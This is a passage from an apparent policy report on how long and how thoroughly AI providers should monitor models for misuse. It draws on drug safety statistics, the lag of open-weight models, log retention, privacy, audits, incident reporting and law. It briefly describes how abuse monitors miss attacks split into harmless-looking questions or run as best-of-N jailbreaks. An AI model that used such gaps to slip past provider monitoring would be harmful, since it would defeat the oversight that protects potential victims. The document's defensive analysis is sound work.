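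Putting 4.2 years into the formula implies that 81 per cent of drugs would have a safety event within ten years, but the real share was 30.8 per cent. The estimate is too high because 4.2 years is the median for only the drugs that had an event. A constant rate that matches the real share is about 3.7 per cent a year, less than a quarter of the rate calculated from the median. At that rate, it would take 19 years for half of all drugs to have an event.

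The three-year median for misuse has the same defect. The true hazard rate for a new model picked at random is probably lower than any in the table at the start of this section, though nobody knows by how much.

Drug records also allow a rough test of whether the hazard is constant. If it is, a quarter of first events come by about 0.4 times the median and three-quarters by twice the median. Onakpoya and colleagues give the quartiles for withdrawn medicines launched after 1960. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) gives them for cancer drugs that the FDA let onto the market before companies had confirmed the benefit.

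| Interval | Median | Quartiles under a constant hazard | Actual quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn medicines, launch to first reported reaction | 4 years | 1.7 and 8 years | 1 and 10 years |
| Withdrawn medicines, launch to first withdrawal | 10 years | 4.2 and 20 years | 3 and 19 years |
| Early-approved cancer drugs, approval to first safety action | 2.2 years | 0.9 and 4.4 years | 1.3 and 3.8 years |

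A constant hazard fits the data fairly well. First reports are more spread out than it predicts, as expected if some drugs are much riskier than others. The cancer drugs show the opposite pattern, with few problems in the first year and then a cluster, perhaps because safety studies take time to report. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, found that the first severe safety event came after 4.0 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9. A constant hazard would make those two numbers equal, though only 31 drugs had such an event. All these studies stopped at some date, so they miss the longest lags.

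Harms can continue to surface many years after release. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20 per cent chance over 25 years of acquiring a boxed warning or leaving the market.

How hard people look for harm affects what they find. Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 13 had compulsory follow-up studies that included safety analyses, and 12 of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 62 per cent of the other 39. The studies may have uncovered harm, or the regulator may have required safety analyses for drugs it already distrusted. The groups are small, but a lack of recorded problems is clearly weaker evidence that a drug is safe if it has had no safety study. The same applies to an AI model with no recorded problems.

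### How long regulators require follow-up

The FDA, the American regulator, bases the length of follow-up for gene therapy on how long the product stays in the body. It recommends fifteen years for treatments whose carrier virus inserts itself into the patient's DNA, up to fifteen for gene editing, and up to five for AAV, a common carrier virus that generally does not insert itself. Products that disappear quickly, such as RNA, normally need no follow-up. A company can ask to change the period as it collects data.

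That principle applies to AI better than any fixed number of years does. Monitoring of a hosted model can end soon after its provider withdraws it, but the need to monitor an open-weight model has no natural end date. Things people made with a hosted model can also outlast it, like the surveillance system in Mali that runs without Claude.

Long-term monitoring commitments tend to be hard to keep. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* checked, a median of about seven years after cancer drugs were approved, whether companies had completed the follow-up studies that regulators required. In Europe, companies had completed all the required studies for half of the approved uses, but on time for only one. In the United States, they had completed them all on time for five of seventeen approved uses. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* reports that keeping patients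 enrolled for fifteen years is difficult even in small, well-run registries. An AI company that promised ten years of monitoring might change owners or close before the ten years were up.

The comparison with medicines fails mainly because misuse is intentional. Unlike side effects, misusers look for victims, learn from failure and switch to another model when developers become alert. Zhipu's staff, for example, switched to a less protected model. A drug's molecule also stays the same, while people can give an AI model new tools and find ways around its safeguards within weeks. A constant hazard is therefore a worse approximation for AI than for drugs.

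Harm from a drug is also easier to trace than harm from an AI model. A patient who falls ill knows which pills they took and usually has a doctor who can report the illness. Someone who lost their savings to a fraudster rarely knows whether a model wrote the messages, let alone which one. Drug records therefore probably understate how long it takes to detect harm from AI. But a popular model can reach more people in its first month than most drugs reach in years, so rare harms may happen sooner.

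### The adaptation buffer

While only hosted models have a new ability, providers can see in their logs what people try to do with it. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, few signs of misuse in those logs may only mean that misusers have switched to the open-weight model.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, describes an "adaptation buffer". It starts when it becomes clear from leading models what criminals will soon be able to do, and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner argues that governments should use this time to strengthen defences, because keeping a given ability out of everyone's hands permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as it became cheaper. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance through trials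 of how much a model helps novices.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, agree that restricted access provides extra time but warn that time alone achieves nothing. They compare it to China's lockdowns, which kept COVID-19 out for two years but were followed by a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had taken effective vaccines. Restricted access also delays useful products, prevents outsiders from checking companies' claims and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

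Estimates of the buffer's length are based on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated attacks on company networks, one of which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

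The research group Epoch AI separately tracks how far open models are behind closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three months in late 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a longer gap on those with private questions.

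| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Half a year is a reasonable working figure for how long to monitor an AI model for use in hacking, though there are good reasons to think it too short or too long.

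The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that open developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. If so, their models lag further behind in real use than on the usual benchmarks. But the lag measured on private tests may be too large, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly, and because some closed developers had seen part of the supposedly private questions. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tests to bring out their best performance.

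All these figures also measure only gaps that have already closed. The open model DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview in January 2025, four months after o1-preview's release, but nobody could have known in September 2024 that the gap would be four months. The average leaves out any ability that no open model has yet matched, so a sudden leap by closed models would not show up until open models had caught up. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American test, found the new Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models.

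The buffer may also start earlier or later than a model's release. If a company finds a dangerous ability in testing and tells defenders at once, they gain weeks or months. But Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may not find every dangerous ability before release, and that some may become apparent only once a model is widely available. In those cases, much of the buffer has passed by the time anyone discovers the ability.

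The buffer also ends gradually. Open-weight models need expensive hardware or a hosting company, although AISI found them much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. The simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year. By October 2026, its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

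After the buffer ends, the provider still needs to monitor its hosted model to stop its own customers from causing harm. Many criminals kept using Claude when open models of similar ability were available. However, the provider learns less from its logs about what is happening elsewhere.

The buffer before open models catch up with a closed model is short compared with most lags between a technology's release and its first serious misuse. When both are counted from the closed model's release, the constant-hazard formula gives the chance that the first serious misuse happens before open models catch up.

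| Median onset lag | Buffer of 4 months | Buffer of 7 months | Buffer of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 year | 21% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 years | 7% | 13% | 18% |

If people misuse a new ability as quickly as they misused image generators and coding agents, monitoring the hosted model will often reveal the problem while there is still time to prepare. If misuse takes a median of three years to surface, monitoring during a seven-month buffer will reveal it about one time in eight. In that case, hospitals and water companies that wait for a serious incident before strengthening their defences would usually start after anyone could download the means of attack.

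## What monitoring has to include

Monitoring a model for years achieves little if nobody can see the misuse or the provider has already deleted the evidence. In many of the slow cases, somebody had evidence or a warning long before anyone acted on it. Facebook had the records that connected its fake American accounts, and activists in Myanmar had reported threatening posts for years. Each failure suggests something that monitoring of AI models should include.

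### Searching old records

Investigators could establish several dates in the case histories only by searching old records. Facebook found the Russian ads in 2017 by reviewing two years of purchases. Because Symantec still had the data, Bilge and Dumitraş could show that zero-day attacks had lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. With data from only the last 30 days before each disclosure, they would have seen that attackers were using a flaw but not when the attacks had started.

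In a retrospective search, investigators look through past activity for a newly discovered pattern, such as a sequence of commands or a set of web addresses. They can use it to date the first misuse and find other victims, but only from records that still exist. The periods in the table come from OpenAI, Google's *Additional usage policies*, Google Cloud, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

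| Service | What the provider keeps to detect abuse | How long | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Customers approved for zero retention |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | None listed |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts that look suspicious | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
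| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Some businesses, temporarily |
| Claude consumer plans | Chats flagged by automated checks | Up to 2 years | – |

Thirty days is short compared with some of the operations that Anthropic has described. If somebody noticed each operation as it ended, a 30-day log would hold all of the three-week series of attacks using a stolen Claude key and roughly all of the two operations that lasted a month, but only about a ninth of the nine-month campaign against Vietnam.

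Keeping flagged chats for two years helps only with patterns that the automated checks already recognise. No automated check caught the Vietnam campaign, so keeping only flagged chats would have discarded the evidence. Anthropic also keeps the scores that its checks give to flagged chats for up to seven years. Those scores help researchers study known kinds of abuse, but researchers can't use scores from 2025 to find a technique that nobody was looking for then.

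### Zero-retention contracts

Some businesses, especially in regulated industries such as banking and health care, have contracts that require the provider to discard each prompt and response after processing it. Automated checks still run, but according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), existing checks examine each interaction separately. They can therefore miss an attacker who splits a break-in into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Discarding the records also prevents the provider from searching past interactions.

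For this reason Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its strongest models when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Many customers objected, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed compromises. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content with the customer or stores it encrypted under keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

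Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company began to introduce this autumn. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, and the alerts go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer has to find staff to read them.

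Sending alerts to the customer should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works badly if the customer is the misuser or a reseller that prefers not to know what its users are doing. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations, and its automatic blocking still applies to them. But searching for a newly discovered pattern would depend on whether the customer had kept the logs.

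OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would give a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

### The privacy case against longer storage

The digital rights group EFF argues that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and private litigants will eventually ask for it. People ask chatbots how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive partner, and may stop asking if they think someone else could read the question. EFF wants companies to keep less data, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish how many demands they receive.

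Police are already asking AI companies for users' chats. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to search its users' prompts to identify an unknown person. According to Stanford CIS (2026), OpenAI hands over content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to get. Perkins Coie, a law firm, says it is unsettled whether the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations from warrantless searches.

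A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In a copyright lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including ones that users had deleted. An opinion piece in The Hill argues that neither the company nor its privacy policy could have prevented the consequences. Tech Policy Press published a warning about the danger to survivors of domestic violence, who may have deleted a conversation for their own safety. Stored conversations also attract thieves, and *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything* (2026) argues that breach notification laws don't settle how much data a company should have kept.

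The drawbacks of storing records grow in proportion to how long they are kept. A provider that keeps records for a year instead of 30 days holds about twelve times as many at any moment, and nearly all of the extra records belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

Providers respond to privacy concerns by saying that few people can read the records. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers see flagged conversations, and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These controls protect users from curious employees but not from a court order. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds gives stronger protection because the provider can't read the records or hand over their contents, though the police can still go to the customer.

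Misuse harms privacy too. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion stole thousands of people's personal records, and earlier detection would have protected some of them. Deleting conversations quickly therefore also harms some people, though this does not justify keeping everyone's conversations for years.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep most conversations for about a month and to keep a broad class of technical requests, such as those involving computer break-ins or dangerous biology, for a year or more under strict rules on access. Software would have to sort the requests and would make mistakes. But it is much easier to tell whether a request concerns computer networks than whether it is part of a crime, so this sorting would lose less evidence than keeping only flagged conversations.

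### Letting outsiders check

When only the maker holds the evidence, nobody else can tell how much the maker has missed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* addresses part of this problem. It belongs to a voluntary code of practice through which AI companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

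These evaluators get access to the model but not to the records of its use. They could show that it would help with a break-in, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had used it for one. The UN investigators in Myanmar had a similar problem with Facebook.

Outsiders could test the monitoring without reading anyone's conversations. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, recommends that developers periodically test their detection systems with people who pose as attackers. Suppose an auditor stages 50 fake operations and the provider's monitors catch 30, or 60 per cent. After a year with no known serious misuse, the upper bound on the yearly rate would then be five cases instead of three.

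The true bound would probably be even higher, because staged attacks imitate methods the testers already know. Even so, this test would give regulators a number that no provider now reports.

### Reports from victims and researchers

A Gmail user exposed the DigiNotar break-in, and a Microsoft engineer found the XZ backdoor because his logins were slow. Providers need a way for people like these to report what they notice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that some AI developers offer the public no way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what happened.

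Monitoring needs more than a reporting form. Facebook had one in Myanmar, but it was in English, and the people who received the warnings could not act on them. NIST recommends rewards and legal protection for people who report problems in good faith, and a formal process for deciding on their complaints promptly. A named person with the power to restrict the product should also be responsible for the decision.

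Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, medicines and dams. Eight had official or company systems in addition to independent databases. Wei and Heim think AI may come to resemble pesticides, where several reporting systems are needed because farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories each know part of what has gone wrong. They consider the independent AI databases a good start, but companies have little involvement and entries often lack the details needed to prevent similar incidents.

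They also warn against using one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who expect a fine tend to keep quiet. American aviation avoids this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system for the regulator. An AI company might tell such a body about an operation it missed for nine months, but would have good reason to hide the same failure from an agency that could fine it.

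Companies also need to share what they find with one another. The Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps used models from three developers, and each developer could see only the activity on its own models. NIST recommends collecting verified reports in a common format and sharing them with other developers and incident databases. Each report should give at least the date of the first known misuse, the date of detection and who noticed. Researchers could then calculate detection lags without relying on each company's choice of case studies. Technical details may have to stay confidential because, as Wei and Heim note, information about security weaknesses can also help attackers.

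### Watching an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model has no usage logs to search, so monitoring the model means looking for signs of misuse elsewhere. NIST asks the sites that host models to monitor for misuse and share what they find. These sites can count downloads and track modified copies, particularly those whose makers advertise that the safeguards are gone. Companies that rent out computers to run open models can check requests much as providers of hosted models do.

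Neither can detect a copy on somebody's own machine. The European code's monitoring methods include searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. The record suggests such searches are worth doing. Check Point found criminals discussing ChatGPT on their forums within weeks of its release, and the Internet Watch Foundation learned through its hotline what offenders were doing with open image generators. Criminals also exaggerate, so a boast on a forum is better treated as a reason to investigate than as confirmed misuse.

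Crime statistics can show harm that nobody has traced to a model. Suppose police record 1,000 voice scams a month and a new voice generator adds 50. Chance alone would often move the monthly total by about 30, so the increase would be hard to see in the first month. After four months there would be 200 extra cases against a chance variation of about 60, which would be fairly clear. In practice, detecting the increase would take longer, because real figures also change with the season and with people's willingness to report. The total also would not show which generator the criminals had used.

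The developer could add a watermark, a hidden signal, to the model's output to help investigators trace it. A determined user can often remove the watermark, so a missing one is only weak evidence that the output came from elsewhere.

Under the code's definition, monitoring ends when the company stops making the model available. This fits open models badly because copies may stay online, as copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

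Developers also can't recall a model when monitoring reveals misuse. They can at most warn likely victims, release defences and hold back the next model. NIST advises planning how evidence of misuse will affect later releases, especially when access to the current model can't be reduced.

### Recording attempts and agreeing on triggers

Monitoring has to include failed attempts, because a record of only successful attacks encourages people to underestimate the threat. Aum Shinrikyo's helicopter crashed in 1994, and for years afterwards officials could read failures like that as evidence that drones were not a serious threat.

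Monitoring has to include failed attempts and how far each one got, as well as successes. Suppose a provider records 100 attempts to break into companies with its model, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the success rate is probably below 3 per cent. If there are 1,000 attempts the next year, that limit allows for up to 30 successes, even if the attackers are no better at it. A provider that recorded only successes could not tell whether there had been five failed attempts or 500, and it would not notice if attackers began to get further before failing.

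The European code uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. A company may have to revise its risk assessment after a near miss, but the code's reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. Companies could report near misses to a body like the one NASA runs, since they have less reason to fear punishment for harm that never happened.

Records lead to action only if somebody has decided beforehand how much risk is too much. Under the code, companies must define measurable risk levels in advance, and if the risk becomes unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical to define the levels in advance because this stops companies from changing their tolerance just before a release. But companies choose the levels themselves, and the code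 requires them to base the levels on what a model can do, with evidence of actual misuse as an optional addition.

A trigger based on misuse would name an observation, an action, a deadline and a person responsible. For example, a company that runs an image generator could agree that if users digitally undress real people with it, a named executive will switch off photo editing within two days. The company would also release no related feature until testers had tried and failed to reproduce the abuse. Users were already undressing people with Grok in May 2025, so such a rule might have stopped X from releasing the feature that spread the abuse in December.

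A trigger that shut down a whole model after a single confirmed misuse could let one criminal cut off millions of people, and it would give staff a strong reason not to confirm misuse. It would be better to restrict the misused ability first and withdraw the model only if that failed.

### What the law requires

The EU's rules come closest to a duty to look for slow harms. The code requires companies to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market and to collect information that might later explain an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission considers collecting this information essential because evidence is often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of an incident. But companies choose their own monitoring methods, and the code sets no minimum period for keeping usage records. Its five-year rule covers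 documents about incidents, so it helps only after somebody has recognised one.

The code is voluntary, but companies that reject it must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Three American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It also creates a hotline for the public, according to Wei and Heim. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's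 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

| Rule | Reporting or audit duty | Does it fix how long to monitor? | Does it require a search for slow harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Until the model leaves the market | Partly, through continuous monitoring |
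| California's SB 53 | 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | No | Only if auditors examine past use |

A reporting deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, so it cannot shorten the time the company takes to notice. If a hacking campaign like the one against Vietnam caused reportable harm, regulators would hear about it after about nine months and two weeks under a 15-day rule, and after about nine months and three days under a 72-hour rule. Short deadlines help warn other potential victims. On their own, they may also reward a company that looks less carefully, since it has less to report.

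A law aimed at slow harms would also have to require providers, at a minimum, to keep a defined set of records for a defined time and to search them again whenever they or another company discovered a new kind of misuse. Illinois's audits could check compliance if the auditors see usage records as well as policies.

### Warning defenders before the misuse

Governments could also learn about a danger before anybody misuses it. Some researchers have proposed adapting the coordinated disclosure of software flaws to dangerous AI abilities. Developers and outside researchers would report an ability to a government coordinator, who would pass it to agencies that could prepare defences before the public heard about it. For example, if a model became good at breaking into water companies' systems, the companies could start repairs before criminals had a similar model.

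This would extend the adaptation buffer, but only if companies are willing to report. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the American government banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 and lifted the ban at the end of the month. It argues that after such improvised decisions, an executive who found a dangerous biological ability might hesitate to tell the government. Executives would have less to fear from a coordinator that couldn't punish them and from triggers that everyone knew in advance. Reports would still achieve little unless agencies had the staff and money to act on them.

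### Monitoring or restricting access

Monitoring is a poor substitute for restricting access when the first misuse could be catastrophic or when nobody can undo the release. A provider that notices an extortionist after a month can protect later victims, but noticing an epidemic after a month might not save many people. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that software makers needed only weeks with Mythos to find and repair many flaws, whereas vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance take far longer to prepare. Monitoring can also be too slow for ordinary crime, since some hackers take over a company's systems within hours.

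Restrictions depend on predictions, which are often wrong. NIST warns that dangerous abilities are hard to foresee and that test results may not hold in the real world. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse that, as far as anyone knows, never became serious. A restriction also burdens every legitimate user from the first day, while people who intend harm may switch to another model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that a licensing system with unclear standards could reward companies for good relations with the government as much as for safety.

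Monitoring provides much of the evidence needed to correct such mistakes. Without it, a company can't tell whether a filter is stopping criminals or only hindering legitimate biologists, and has no good basis for relaxing a restriction. Releasing a hosted model, watching it closely and restricting particular uses as problems appear makes sense for fraud, fake images and most hacking, because each crime does limited harm and the provider can improve its defences after every case.

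Dangerous biology is different, because the harm could be enormous and, as Righetti's estimates imply, a long period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety. It is safer there to restrict access first, then use monitoring to decide when and for whom to loosen the restriction. The same approach makes sense for any open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability, since its developer cannot reverse the release.
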